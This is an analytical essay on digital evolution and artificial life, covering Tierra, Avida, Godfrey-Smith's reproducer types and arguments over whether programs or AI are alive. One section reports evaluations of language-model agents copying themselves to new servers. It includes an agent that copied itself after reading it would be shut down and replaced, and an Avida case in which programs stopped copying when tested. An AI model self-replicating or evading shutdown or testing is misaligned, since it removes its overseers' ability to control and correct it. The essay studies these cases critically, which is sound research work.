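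The 2024 paper concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other, a conclusion two of its authors have since helped to revise. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests individual programs by running them against random data for several generations, so they could find the first replicator even if it died out before taking over. In the soup, the first replicator appeared after about 5 million programs on average, compared with about 29 million when they sampled entirely random programs. When they sampled programs in which about half of the bytes were instructions, it took only 450,000, and a further small adjustment reduced this to 94,000.

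They also tried mutating programs that never interacted. With the best mixture of bytes, finding a replicator took about 0.5 to 1.9 million programs, depending on the mutation rate, which was faster than the soup. With all bytes equally likely, it took at least 200 million. So interaction seems to help, probably by filling the soup with useful instructions, but a person who knows which bytes are instructions can do better by choosing the mixture by hand. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction is not an unusually powerful way to find replicators, although replicators need it to spread. This is a significant correction, but the replicators in the soup still appeared without anyone writing them or selecting for copying.

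### Simple, collective and scaffolded reproducers

The replicators in the soup still had a lot of help. The researchers supplied a copy instruction, a computer to carry it out and a steady stream of partners to overwrite. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, offers a way to classify such cases. Reproduction, on his initial analysis, is the production of a new individual by one or more existing individuals of the same kind, which are the main cause of it. He distinguishes three kinds of reproducer:

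- **Simple reproducers**, such as bacteria, contain their own machinery for reproducing and have no parts that can reproduce by themselves.
- **Collective reproducers**, such as animals made of cells, have parts that can also reproduce.
- **Scaffolded reproducers**, such as viruses and chromosomes, depend on machinery outside themselves.

Von Neumann's automaton is a simple reproducer, at least within its grid. Quines, computer viruses and the programs in the soup are scaffolded reproducers. Language models are too, because a model's weights are a file that other software and hardware have to copy. A group of AI agents might count as a collective reproducer if its members could copy themselves and the group could divide. But Godfrey-Smith points out that when a herd of buffalo grows and splits, it is unclear whether the herd has reproduced or only the buffalo have.

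People, not the models themselves, initiate most copying of language models. A company decides how many copies to run, and its engineers start them. Apple growers do something similar. Godfrey-Smith notes that every Red Delicious tree derives from a single tree in Iowa. Growers propagate the trees, and the apple's qualities help explain why there are so many.

It is also unclear whether running more copies of a model is reproduction at all. Thousands of aspen trunks can grow from one root system, and some biologists count them as one individual that has grown. The ecologist Daniel Janzen argued that all the dandelions descended asexually from one seed form a single scattered organism, like a large tree without a trunk. By the same reasoning, ten thousand running copies of one model would be one large individual, though someone who counts physically separate units would count ten thousand.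 I see no need to pick one way of counting for every purpose, since Godfrey-Smith treats reproduction as a matter of degree along several dimensions.

A stricter view requires parent and offspring to share material, as a dividing cell does with its daughters. The philosopher James Griesemer used such "material overlap" to characterise reproduction. In *Scaffolded Development*, he responds to Godfrey-Smith's objection that the replication of prions and retroviruses does not fit this account. Software does not fit it either, since a file sent to another computer takes none of the original's matter with it. But excluding programs for this reason would also exclude prions and retroviruses.

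For human control, it matters more whether reproduction requires people's cooperation. The geneticist Walter Bodmer argues in *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (Bodmer 2022) that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate "completely without human intervention". An AI agent that can obtain and use computers without anyone's help could come close to this, even if it remains a scaffolded reproducer.

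### Agents that copy themselves

Several groups have tested whether language-model agents can do this. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported success with two models in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). The team's larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 systems, each consisting of a language model and software that let it run commands on a computer. The team chose models whose weights anyone can download. An agent that relies on a company's remote model cannot make an independent copy just by copying its own software, because the company could switch off the original and the copy together.

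The researchers told each agent to replicate itself on a second machine. An attempt succeeded if the model and the agent software were both running there and answered a greeting. Each of the 32 systems made ten attempts. Eleven succeeded at least once, and the best two succeeded in 70% of attempts. One model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in 30%. Models that scored higher on a benchmark of general ability tended to succeed more often (r = 0.69).

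The agents had considerable help. In the instruction, the researchers told them where to request the second machine and gave them the credentials for it. The machine had a suitable processor, and the agents' own weights were in a local folder, next to scripts for starting the model. But they had no step-by-step procedure, and the researchers had deliberately left some necessary software off the list of requirements, so the agents had to work out what was missing. The task tests real technical skill, much as installing any complicated program on a new server does.

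Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they provided the computing resources, and that being able to replicate is different from being inclined to. They tried to test inclination in one scenario, in which an agent read that it would be permanently shut down and replaced by a new version because of the risk that it would replicate itself. It then copied itself to another server, although nobody had explicitly told it to. However, its instructions were to "maintain the system's persistent operation" and preserve ongoing processes during the upgrade. Copying the old system is a fairly natural way to follow those instructions, so the result is weak evidence of any wish to survive.

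The UK government's AI Security Institute tests a wider range of skills with a benchmark called RepliBench. Its tasks cover obtaining computing power and a model's weights, installing a copy and keeping it running. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives success rates for a set of 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time.

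These percentages measure performance on separate component tasks, not the chance that a model could escape and copy itself. The UK AI Security Institute runs the tests in a sealed environment and uses simulated payment processors and cloud providers where it can. It says that a model that fails some of the tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but that passing all of them would not guarantee that it could. In a real attempt, the model would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If there were four steps, each with a 60% chance of success, and a single failure ended the attempt, the overall chance would be about 13%. That chance would be higher if the model could retry and lower if people were watching for it.

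The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. Installing a copy was the main thing the Fudan agents achieved, but their tasks were different, and they had the files and a suitable machine ready. The UK AI Security Institute judged that models released up to October 2025 were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and reported no evidence that any of them had tried to replicate spontaneously. In 2026 researchers reported that language models had copied themselves without authorisation. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites this result in arguing that self-copying could make uncontrolled evolution possible.

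The Fudan test counts an attempt as a success when the copy has the same functions as the original, and the paper describes the goal as "a precise copy". Computers copy data very accurately, so an agent could spread to thousands of machines without producing any inherited differences. Natural selection would then have no inherited variation to act on unless something altered the weights, the instructions or the surrounding software.

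## Do programs evolve by natural selection?

Programs that copy themselves perfectly cannot evolve, so researchers who want to watch evolution in a computer build errors into the copying. The biologist Thomas Ray did this in his Tierra system, which he described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). He wanted to create life in a computer rather than simulate it. He considered a system alive if it copied itself and could keep evolving structures its creator did not design or foresee.

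### Tierra

Tierra is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. Ray had two main reasons for simulating it. Programs that evolved in real machine code might escape and spread like viruses, and they would be hard to eradicate because their code would keep changing. Real machine code is also brittle, meaning that almost any random change to a program breaks it. Ray's language has only 32 instructions, and its programs use patterns instead of numerical addresses to specify where to jump. A jump instruction comes with a short pattern, such as 0001, and the computer continues from the nearest complementary pattern, 1110.

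The programs share a block of memory, the soup, with room for 60,000 instructions. Tierra's operating system manages them as follows:

- **Memory:** Each program owns the block it occupies. Other programs can read and run its code but cannot overwrite it.
- **The slicer:** Each program gets a short turn on the processor, one after another.
- **The reaper:** When the soup is about 80% full, the system starts removing the program at the top of a queue. Newborn programs join at the bottom, and a program moves up when it makes errors, so old and faulty programs tend to die first.

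Tierra flips one random bit in the soup for about every 10,000 instructions it executes. It also flips one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy.

Ray wrote a single ancestor program, 80 instructions long, originally to debug the simulator. It could only copy itself. It found the patterns marking its beginning and end, subtracted one address from the other to get its length, reserved a block of memory of that size and copied itself there one instruction at a time. After about 400,000 executed instructions, the soup contained roughly 375 programs.

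Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. Ray traced one way they arise to a single-bit mutation in instruction 42, which is part of the pattern that marks the copying routine. The mutation changes that pattern from 1100 to 1110, the pattern that marks the program's end. The mutant therefore measures itself as 45 instructions long, and its offspring lack the copying routine. They cannot reproduce alone, but when they search for the missing routine, they can find a neighbour's and run it to copy themselves.

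A parasite has less to copy than its host, so it does well in a soup that favours small programs. But when hosts become scarce, most parasites cannot find a copying routine, and they make errors and die. The two populations therefore rise and fall in cycles, like predators and prey. In some runs, resistant 79-instruction hosts evolved, and 51-instruction parasites occasionally got around the resistance. Ray also found hyper-parasites, which take over the processor of a parasite that runs their code and use it to copy themselves from then on. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct. Some of the hyper-parasites' descendants could reproduce only beside similar programs, and 27-instruction cheats then evolved to exploit this cooperation.

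Ray had not set a target for any of this. A program succeeded by leaving descendants, and how it could do that depended on which other programs were around. But Ray did control how long each program's turn on the processor lasted. Equal turns favoured short programs, while turns proportional to a program's length favoured neither short nor long ones.

### The origin of a complex function

Parasites arose in Tierra by losing code. A harder question is whether selection can build something that needs many parts working together. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied this in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) using Avida, a later system of self-copying programs that mutate and compete.

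Each population began with 3,600 identical programs on a grid. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 were needed for copying and 35 did nothing. It averaged 0.225 mutations each time it copied itself, and each new program replaced its parent or a neighbour. A program could earn extra processor time by performing logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which gives 0 where both inputs are 1, and otherwise gives 1. Programs had to build every other function from NANDs.

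Lenski and colleagues rewarded programs for performing any of nine functions. Performing a function that needs at least *n* NANDs multiplied a program's processor time by 2ⁿ, so the factor was 2 for NOT and 4 for AND. The hardest function, EQU, gives 1 wherever two strings match. It needs at least five NANDs, so its factor was 32.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
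|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it, even though they tested more genotypes on average than the populations with all nine rewards (21.5 million against 12.2 million). Selection did not favor the simpler functions from which the other populations built EQU, because those functions earned no reward. No particular simpler function was essential, since EQU evolved at least once whichever one or two the researchers left unrewarded.

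Because Avida records every ancestor, the researchers could follow one successful lineage step by step, counting a step each time an offspring differed from its parent. EQU appeared at the 111th step. Of the 111 steps, 45 improved fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. The step just before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs had that genotype, yet one of them produced the offspring that performed EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in that offspring, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a mutation that had been harmful one step earlier.

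Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They reply that evolutionary theory requires such steps, and that the populations without them failed, as the theory predicts. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks selection cannot build complex things, but it leaves open how often such a convenient series of rewards occurs in nature.

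### Evolution or a simulation of it?

The Avida researchers quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote that evolution will occur "whenever and wherever three conditions are met": replication, variation and competition. Like Lewontin's conditions, these do not require any particular material, so computer programs that satisfy them are evolving.

In an ordinary simulation of how a gene spreads among rabbits, the numbers represent rabbits, and no rabbit reproduces. When a program spreads in Avida, however, its code makes more copies of it in the computer's memory. *Introduction to digital evolution* adds that nobody calls evolution in plants a simulation of evolution in animals.

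The philosopher Robert Pennock, one of the Avida researchers, takes a more qualified view in *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007). He argues that a simulation always captures some relevant property of its target and omits another, and that our purposes determine which properties are relevant. Avida therefore simulates organic evolution in one sense and is an instance of evolution in another. It is only a crude model for someone studying how cells repair DNA, but someone studying selection can observe actual selection in it.

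The Nature Institute's *Digital Evolution?* criticises the idea that we can learn how living creatures evolve from organisms programmed to vary, inherit and undergo selection. Part of its complaint is about the artificial world, whose "physics and chemistry" Ray told the University of Delaware Messenger he had predefined. Bacteria didn't make their own physics either, but Ray chose rules under which evolution was likely to work. Tierra therefore provides little evidence of how common evolution would be in other possible worlds. In the experiments with random code, for instance, self-copying programs arose readily in some languages but never in SUBLEQ.

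The researchers also supply an instruction that copies code. But in Tierra and Avida the routine that uses this instruction is part of the program, so mutations can improve it, break it or delete it. Ray contrasts this with simulations in which the computer copies lists of genes that contain no means of copying themselves. The objection applies more strongly to those simulations.

The rewards are a bigger problem for Avida than for Tierra. They multiply together, so a program that performed all nine functions would get 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times as much processor time as one of the same length that performed none. But farmers also decide which cows to breed, and cattle still evolve. Choosing the rewards also doesn't give researchers full control over the result. In another Avida experiment, programs evolved to stop copying themselves whenever the researcher tested them. The objection is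 a good reason for caution about applying the results of digital evolution to animals and plants, but it does not show that digital evolution is fake.

### Why digital evolution stalls

Ray's standard for life was open-ended evolution, a more demanding standard than evolution alone. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) describes it as the continuing production of new, adaptive structures with no built-in limit on diversity or complexity, but says researchers have not agreed on a definition.

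Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues propose grading novelty by how much we have to revise our model of a system to describe it. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) explains that variation fits the existing model, innovation changes the model, and transformation changes the concepts we use to build models. A system is open-ended if it keeps producing innovations and transformations. Another 80-instruction program in Tierra is only a variation. The first parasite was arguably an innovation, because a model of self-sufficient programs cannot describe it.

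In the 1990s the philosopher Mark Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard developed a measure called evolutionary activity. It gives each component of a system, such as a genotype, a counter that rises while the component persists. A high count can result from selection or luck, so researchers also run a "shadow" version of the system in which chance alone decides what reproduces, and treat only counts above the shadow's as signs of adaptation. If new components keep passing this threshold and total activity keeps growing, evolution appears to be open-ended. In 1997 Bedau, Packard and colleagues compared two artificial systems with the fossil record and found sustained growth only in the fossils.

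The result of such a test depends on what counts as a component. *TerraLingua* (2026) points out that most definitions require researchers to choose the entities and dimensions in advance, although an open-ended system should produce kinds of novelty that nobody anticipated.

*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) observes that most artificial systems show a burst of adaptation and then stagnate. One would expect this in the Avida experiment, which offered only nine rewards. The lineage that the researchers followed eventually earned all of them, and after that a program could gain little except by copying itself more efficiently.

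Tierra had no list of rewards for programs to exhaust, but its mutation rate may have limited their length. Copying flipped one bit per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions, so an 80-instruction program averaged at most 0.08 errors per copy, while a 1,000-instruction program averaged between 0.4 and 1. Two of Ray's communities died soon after their dominant programs reached 700 to 1,400 instructions. Ray had not lowered the mutation rate as the programs grew, and he suspected that programs of that length could no longer copy themselves accurately.

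Another limit is that programs can do little to change their world. Early photosynthetic bacteria released oxygen into the Earth's air and so made new ways of living possible, but no Tierran program could add an instruction to the language. *Creativity in Evolution* therefore stresses that researchers need to plan the organisms' world and the ways they can affect one another, as well as the organisms themselves. Tierra's most interesting results came from interactions, since parasites changed what it took for a host to succeed.

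Programs can also change suddenly after a long period of stagnation. In Ray's long runs, programs stayed around 80 instructions long for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs of 400 to 800 instructions then took over within another one or two million executed instructions. A researcher who had stopped one of these runs earlier would have concluded that no further change was coming. A finite run also cannot prove that novelty will continue forever.

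Recent projects try to remove some of these limits. *Hash Chemistry* (2026) continues work by Hiroki Sayama, whose model assigns fitness to groups of any size using a hash function, a rule that turns data of any length into a number. Evolution therefore never runs out of larger groups to try. But the numbers are arbitrary, so a larger group with a higher score is not better at doing anything. *Genesis* (2026) is a platform for studying evolution that, like Tierra, has no fitness function.

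Other projects use AI models. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), a model repeatedly generates a new target, and the computer adjusts a simulation to match it. The project scores open-endedness as one minus the greatest similarity between the latest image and any earlier one. This measures visual novelty, but an image can look new without anything in it being better adapted. *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026) uses population-based training to look for open-ended behaviour. This method runs many versions in parallel, compares them by a measure that someone still has to define, and replaces weaker ones with altered copies of stronger ones.

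*TerraLingua* claims open-ended development among language-model agents without preset objectives. But the agents learned a vast number of human ideas in training, so it is hard to tell how much of the novelty is their own. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* proposes a "food chain" in which programs live off one another's output, so that the conditions for success keep changing. This might work, but it is only a proposal, and Tierra's programs also exploited one another yet still went through long periods of stasis.

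### Degrees of natural selection

Godfrey-Smith offers an alternative to asking whether a population simply does or doesn't evolve by natural selection. He calls a population Darwinian if it has the capacity to do so, and treats this as a matter of degree. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists the properties he uses, which he does not claim are complete:

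- **Fidelity of heredity (H):** how closely offspring resemble their parents.
- **Abundance of variation (V):** how much the members differ.
- **Competition (α):** how far one member's reproduction comes at the expense of another's.
- **Continuity (C):** whether small changes in traits cause only small changes in fitness.
- **Intrinsic character (S):** whether success depends on a member's own traits, such as limb length, or on accidents, such as lightning.

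Marginal cases only partly resemble paradigm cases, which can evolve new and useful structures. Dennett, in a review with replies by Godfrey-Smith, explains the problems that arise when H, S or C is very low. If H is very low, adaptations disappear faster than they accumulate. If S is very low, success is close to random. If C is very low, a population gets stuck because no path of small improvements leads anywhere better. The Avida populations that could earn a reward only for EQU illustrate this last problem.

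O'Connor doubts that single numbers can capture these properties. In one population, fitness might vary fairly smoothly across all possible traits. In another, it might be flat for half of them and jagged for the rest, yet both populations could have the same average C. Godfrey-Smith responds by using rough levels such as high and low, which are enough to compare very different populations.

| Population | Fidelity of heredity | Source of variation | Who or what selects |
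|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | Very high, with most divisions copying the genome without error | Copying errors, and genes from other bacteria | The environment, including other organisms |
| Avida programs | High, with about 0.2 mutations per copy in the ancestor | Copying errors, at rates researchers set | Competition for space and processor time, under rewards researchers set |
| Candidates in an evolutionary algorithm | As high as the designer chooses | Random changes, and mixing of parents | A fitness function that people write |
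| Successive commercial AI models | Uneven, as developers keep some code, data and methods, and sometimes weights | Mostly deliberate changes by engineers | Developers, and indirectly their customers |

Bacteria are a paradigm case of evolution by natural selection, and Avida programs come fairly close. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) argues that reproductive competition is a core feature of paradigm cases. Avida guarantees this competition because every birth on a full grid replaces another program.

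Evolutionary algorithms differ from natural evolution mainly in who controls the process. Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021), in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms*, note that fitness is implicit in nature, whereas most genetic algorithms, a common type of evolutionary algorithm, have an explicit fitness function. Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012), in *Embodied artificial evolution*, add that experimenters can design every component, and that a central loop usually handles both reproduction and survival. Designers can also give a candidate more than two parents. These populations may still score higher on S than bacteria do, because a candidate's score usually depends on its own traits and not on accidents such as lightning strikes.

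Commercial AI models are harder to classify, partly because it is unclear whether a new model is the offspring of an old one. Dennett put a similar case to Godfrey-Smith, in which a computer program combines a couple's sequenced genomes as sexual reproduction would, and a laboratory builds the resulting DNA and uses it to produce a baby. Godfrey-Smith agreed that the baby is the couple's offspring, because what matters is "the re-creation of structure in a new generation". By this standard, a model could inherit traits through files and engineers. A new model that starts from an old one's weights, or trains on its output, has a fairly clear parent. If engineers train a new model from scratch on similar data, the two may be alike mainly because of that data.

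Even where there is inheritance, successive commercial models seem a marginal case of evolution by natural selection. They are few, and their success depends partly on price and marketing, which lowers S. Engineers also make most changes because they expect them to help. Lewontin's conditions don't require variation to be random, but when engineers choose changes this well, their foresight explains more of the improvement than selection does.

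The many running copies of one model are an even more marginal case, because they are normally identical. Godfrey-Smith describes something similar in animals. Only eggs and sperm can found a new generation, so whether a cell leaves descendants in that generation depends on its location in the body rather than on how well it functions. He calls this loss of evolutionary independence "de-Darwinizing".

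Writers on AI risk distinguish a breeder setting, in which people decide which systems to copy, from an ecosystem setting, in which copying depends on which systems survive in an open environment. Today's commercial models are mostly in a breeder setting. Agents that copied themselves with small heritable changes, and spread or died out without anyone choosing among them, would be much closer to bacteria.

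## Is a digital organism alive, or a model of something alive?

Digital organisms, the self-copying programs in systems like Tierra and Avida, really multiply and evolve inside a computer, but whether any of them is alive is a separate question. Christopher Langton thought such programs could be alive, a view known as strong artificial life. His 1989 essay in the proceedings of the first artificial life conference is still the usual starting point for that view.

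### Langton's argument

In *Artificial Life*, a shortened later version of the essay, Langton compares organisms to machines. In the early twentieth century, Alan Turing and other logicians worked out how to describe a mechanical procedure as a list of simple steps, without saying what would carry them out. An adding machine could then be made of brass wheels or transistors and still be the same machine. Langton expected the same to be true of organisms. Rocha (2026), in *The logical mechanisms of life*, quotes the essay's main assumption, that "the 'logical form' of an organism can be separated from its material basis" and that being alive belongs to the form. If so, anything with the same organisation as a living thing is also alive, whatever it is made of.

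Langton's best-known example was boids, a 1980s program in which simulated birds follow three rules. Each bird avoids colliding with its neighbours, matches their speed and direction, and stays close to them. A flock forms even though none of the rules describes one. Langton admitted that boids are nothing like birds, but he held that flocking boids and flocking birds are "two instances of the same phenomenon". He applied the word "artificial" to the parts, not to the process that emerges from them. He concluded that artificial life would be genuine life made of different stuff.

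The example is persuasive because flocking is how things move relative to one another. But the program also represents flying, and boids do not actually fly. So some of what birds do carries over to a computer and some does not, and Langton needed to show that life, like flocking, does carry over.

Von Neumann saw the difficulty in his own self-reproducing machine, which he first imagined floating on a pond among spare parts and later moved to a grid of cells. By treating the parts as given, he wrote, "one has thrown half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half, because he no longer had to explain how real matter could form them. Langton answers that which half matters more depends on the question, and that the interesting half remains for anyone who wants to know how lifelike behaviour emerges from simple interactions. This is a good defence of the research, but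 it doesn't show that lifelike behaviour is enough for life.

### The storm that wets nothing

The usual objection is that a simulated hurricane, however detailed, makes nothing wet. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad applied this point to life in 1994. Olson (1997), in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, quotes him as saying that digital organisms are symbols that we can interpret as alive, but are "no more alive than a virtual furnace is hot".

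This objection rests on a distinction between simulations and realisations that the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee had already drawn in the same volume as Langton's essay. A simulation consists of symbols that stand for something else, while a realisation is a material thing that performs the function itself. Pattee added that a simulation's accuracy need not be related to how well a realisation works. For example, a crude wing of wood and canvas can carry a glider, even though an extremely accurate computer model of a wing provides no lift.

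This objection is about what a system does, regardless of what it is made of. A dialysis machine is made of plastic and pumps, but it does part of a kidney's job because it removes waste from real blood. A program that simulates a kidney doesn't clean any blood, and wouldn't even if it ran on a computer built from living cells.

The physicist Steen Rasmussen argued in 1992 that life in a computer should be possible, because a universal computer can simulate any physical process, life is a physical process, and we have criteria for telling living things from non-living ones. But the same reasoning would prove that a computer can contain a real hurricane. Rasmussen also claimed that an artificial organism must perceive a reality as real to it as ours is to us, in which case simulated rain might wet simulated people. That claim assumes that the program contains somebody to whom things are real,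 which is a large part of what he needed to prove.

Pattee did not rule out strong artificial life. He wrote that we do not restrict life to Earth or to carbon, and asked why we should restrict it to environments that are not symbolic. According to Rocha, Pattee proposed that artificial organisms might count as realisations of life if they emerged from their environment and could perform measurements, that is, sort what they encountered into categories.

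Rocha also raises a problem about evidence. Biologists can study organisms without a general theory of life, because all known organisms share the same biochemistry of DNA, RNA and proteins. Researchers in artificial life build their worlds according to the theory they want to test, and then need a theory to decide whether anything in those worlds is alive. The biologist John Maynard Smith called the field "basically a fact-free science" in 1995. That seems too harsh for experiments whose results were not fixed in advance, such as those in Avida, where programs rewarded only for the hardest function did not evolve it but might have. The criticism applies better to claims to have created life, since no experiment inside the computer could show that the chosen theory of life is correct.

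### Some properties carry over

The philosopher Elliott Sober proposed in 1992 that we consider the properties of living things one at a time. For each property, the question is whether a computation can have it or can only represent it. *Learning from functionalism* (2010), a reprint of his paper, begins with the uncontroversial case of an engineer who uses a computer to calculate what will happen to a bridge under stress. Nobody thinks the computer is a bridge. Population geneticists have used computers in the same way since the 1960s.

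A computation can evolve, because Lewontin's conditions don't require any particular material. But digestion means breaking down food and absorbing the products, so a process that only represents digestion doesn't digest anything, however exact the representation. Similarly, a computer can really play chess, because playing chess consists only of making legal moves in turn, but simulating rain doesn't produce any.

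Descriptions of Avida mix the two kinds of property. An article in The New Atlantis quotes Avida researchers as writing that digital organisms "compete for energy" and have a "computational metabolism". On Sober's analysis, digital organisms literally compete, because one program's success leaves less room and processor time for others. But they don't literally metabolise, because the logic functions a program performs to get processor time are not food, and the program doesn't build a body from them. So a digital organism is an instance of something that evolves and, at most, a model of something that metabolises.

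If we know all this about a digital organism, it is unclear what else calling it alive would tell us. *Life, “Artificial Life,” and Scientific Explanation* (2022), which takes up Sober's challenge to strong artificial life, asks what the concept of life could add to biology beyond the "signs of life". One possible answer is that being alive explains why the signs usually occur together, much as the structure of H₂O explains why water's properties do. Avida's programs have some of the signs without the others. This could mean either that no single thing underlies the signs or that the programs lack what normally produces them, and the experiments don't tell us which.

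### Which object would be alive?

Anyone who says a digital organism is alive should be able to say what the organism is. A hamster is an object we can weigh, but Olson argues that when someone points at a pattern on a screen and says it is alive, it isn't clear what they are pointing at. He considers four candidates for what the organism could be.

- **An abstract pattern of information.** Langton wrote about informational "molecules" taking part in informational "biochemistry". But an abstract pattern cannot change or do anything. If someone edits a program on one computer, only that copy changes. Olson compares calling the program itself alive to calling the species *Elephas maximus* a living thing, in place of the individual elephants.
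- **An electrical process.** Olson objects that an elephant is different from its metabolism, which doesn't weigh five tons or have floppy ears. If processes could be organisms, there would be two living things wherever we thought there was one elephant.
- **An inhabitant of another world.** Some researchers write as if a program creates a separate universe with its own laws. Olson replies that J.R.R. Tolkien would then have created real hobbits by writing a novel. A program supplies far more detail than a novel, but a more detailed description is no more likely to be true of anything.
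- **A material object inside the computer.** This would be a spidery thing of metal and silicon. It could move only by taking over more of the hardware or giving some up, and it would leave a "wiry corpse" when the program stopped.

Olson finds the material object the most defensible of the four, though it is strange. His case against processes is the weakest part of the argument, because it assumes that an elephant is not a process. Dupré holds that every organism is a process, so on his view there is only one elephant, and it is the process.

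Ray (1995) had already given a less strange answer in *The Computational Medium*, which identifies a digital organism's body with the information pattern that makes up its code, stored as voltages in the computer's memory. The organism would then be a particular pattern of electric charges in a particular memory. Unlike an abstract program, this pattern has a location, can change and can cease to exist. It persists even though the memory circuits constantly renew the charges, just as an elephant persists while its matter is replaced.

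This answers Olson's question, but it is hard to reconcile with Ray's other views. He wrote that digital organisms might as well live in a different universe, where the laws of thermodynamics do not affect them. His *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology* makes the same claim about thermodynamics and calls digital organisms "not models of life, but independent instances of life". But electric charges do obey the laws of thermodynamics, which is why computers give off heat and need cooling.

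The pattern also lacks the unity of an animal's body. An operating system can store half of a program on one chip and half on another, or move the whole program to a disk, without changing what it does. In a reply to Christoph Adami, one of Avida's creators, the Nature Institute says he does not claim that digital organisms correspond to any coherent, evolving physical part of the computer.

Treating the organism as a physical thing also makes it easier to see that the memory circuits, not the program, renew the charges. Ray's answer therefore gives the organism a location but not a metabolism.

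### AI as life

The same disagreements have returned in recent writing about AI. In *AI Is Life*, the astrobiologist Sara Walker looks at a thing's history instead of its material. She defines "life" as all objects that the universe can produce only through evolution and selection. Walker argues that ChatGPT is life because it could not exist without human language, which could not exist without billions of years of evolution. Pencils and satellites are also life by this definition. She distinguishes being life from being "alive", which means actively carrying out evolution and selection, so a dead cat is life but isn't alive.

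Walker's conclusion depends on the premise that anything produced by an evolving lineage counts as life. Dupré offers smartphones and termite mounds as counterexamples. The two may not disagree about any fact, since Walker has given the word "life" a wider meaning. In her sense, a language model is life for much the same reason that a pencil is, so her title is less of a discovery about AI than it sounds. Whether the model is also alive, in her sense, depends on whether it takes an active part in evolution.

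Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the 2024 experiments with random code, makes the stronger claim that life is computational. Nautilus' *In the Beginning There Was Computation* uses the Turing machine to explain the background. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. Turing showed that some of these machines are universal, meaning that they can carry out the rules of any other machine if those rules are written on the tape along with the data. Von Neumann's constructor and living cells also work from coded descriptions. On this view, anything that reproduces by reading instructions is computing, and the self-copying programs that arose from random code are "digital life".

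This argument assumes that function matters for life and material doesn't, and that the crucial function is following coded instructions. Cells do follow coded instructions, but they also have to make their parts out of matter, whereas in the random-code experiments the only things made were copies of symbols. Langton himself warned against describing life as a computation. He wrote that if people ever brought life to computers, it would be because computers can be organised in a way that makes them alive.

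The biologist Johannes Jaeger rejects the computational view. In work published in 2024, he argued that algorithms cannot be agents in the way organisms are, and that AI "agents" only imitate agency. In an argument similar to Jonas's, he holds that an organism has goals of its own because it has to keep making itself. He adds that an algorithm works in a "small world", where somebody has already defined the problem and the relevant information, while an organism lives in a "large world", where it has to find out what matters before it can solve anything.

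Language-model agents now handle many loosely specified tasks, and they often decide for themselves which information is relevant. Jaeger could reply that people set the standard of success when they trained the model. His argument would then rest mainly on the premise that a thing's goals are its own only if they arise from the process by which it makes itself.

Langton came to think that natural selection could supply such goals. In *A New Definition of Artificial Life*, written about a decade after the original manifesto, he conceded that a machine could show all the usual functions of life without being alive, just as a black thing need not be a raven. It would lack a purpose of its own, because people assemble artefacts to serve human purposes. But he believed that people could build a machine that went on to reproduce by itself, and that natural selection could then give its descendants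 their own purposes. If he was right, the programs in Tierra might count as alive without ever making their own hardware, whereas on Jaeger's view they could evolve forever without having any goals.

Walker and Jaeger could both be right, because a language model could be a product of evolution without being an agent. Jaeger and Agüera y Arcas disagree more substantially, about whether computation can capture how an organism makes itself.

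### Six systems and four criteria

Xenobots are an unusual test case because software designed them and they consist of living cells. For the first ones, reported in 2020, researchers ran an evolutionary algorithm on simulated bodies built from two kinds of cell, one that contracted and one that didn't. The algorithm scored the bodies on a task such as moving across a surface. The researchers then built some of the winning shapes by hand from the heart and skin cells of embryos of *Xenopus*, the frog genus xenobots are named after. A xenobot is less than a millimetre wide and lives for a week or so on the yolk stored in its cells.

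In *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) note that some people hesitated to call xenobots organisms because they could not reproduce repeatedly. Later versions swim with tiny beating hairs called cilia and heal after damage. In 2021 researchers reported that groups of xenobots could push loose frog cells into piles, and that some piles developed into new xenobots that did the same. The process stopped after a few generations.

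The table applies four criteria to xenobots and five other systems. Metabolism is meant in Boden's strongest sense, which requires a thing to build and maintain its own body. Reproduction is "scaffolded" if it depends on outside machinery.

| System | Metabolism | Reproduction | Evolution | Autopoiesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer virus | No, because the host computer's power doesn't go into building the virus | Yes, scaffolded, because the host carries out the copying | Mostly no, because programmers write most of the changes | No, because it makes neither a boundary nor the machinery that runs it |
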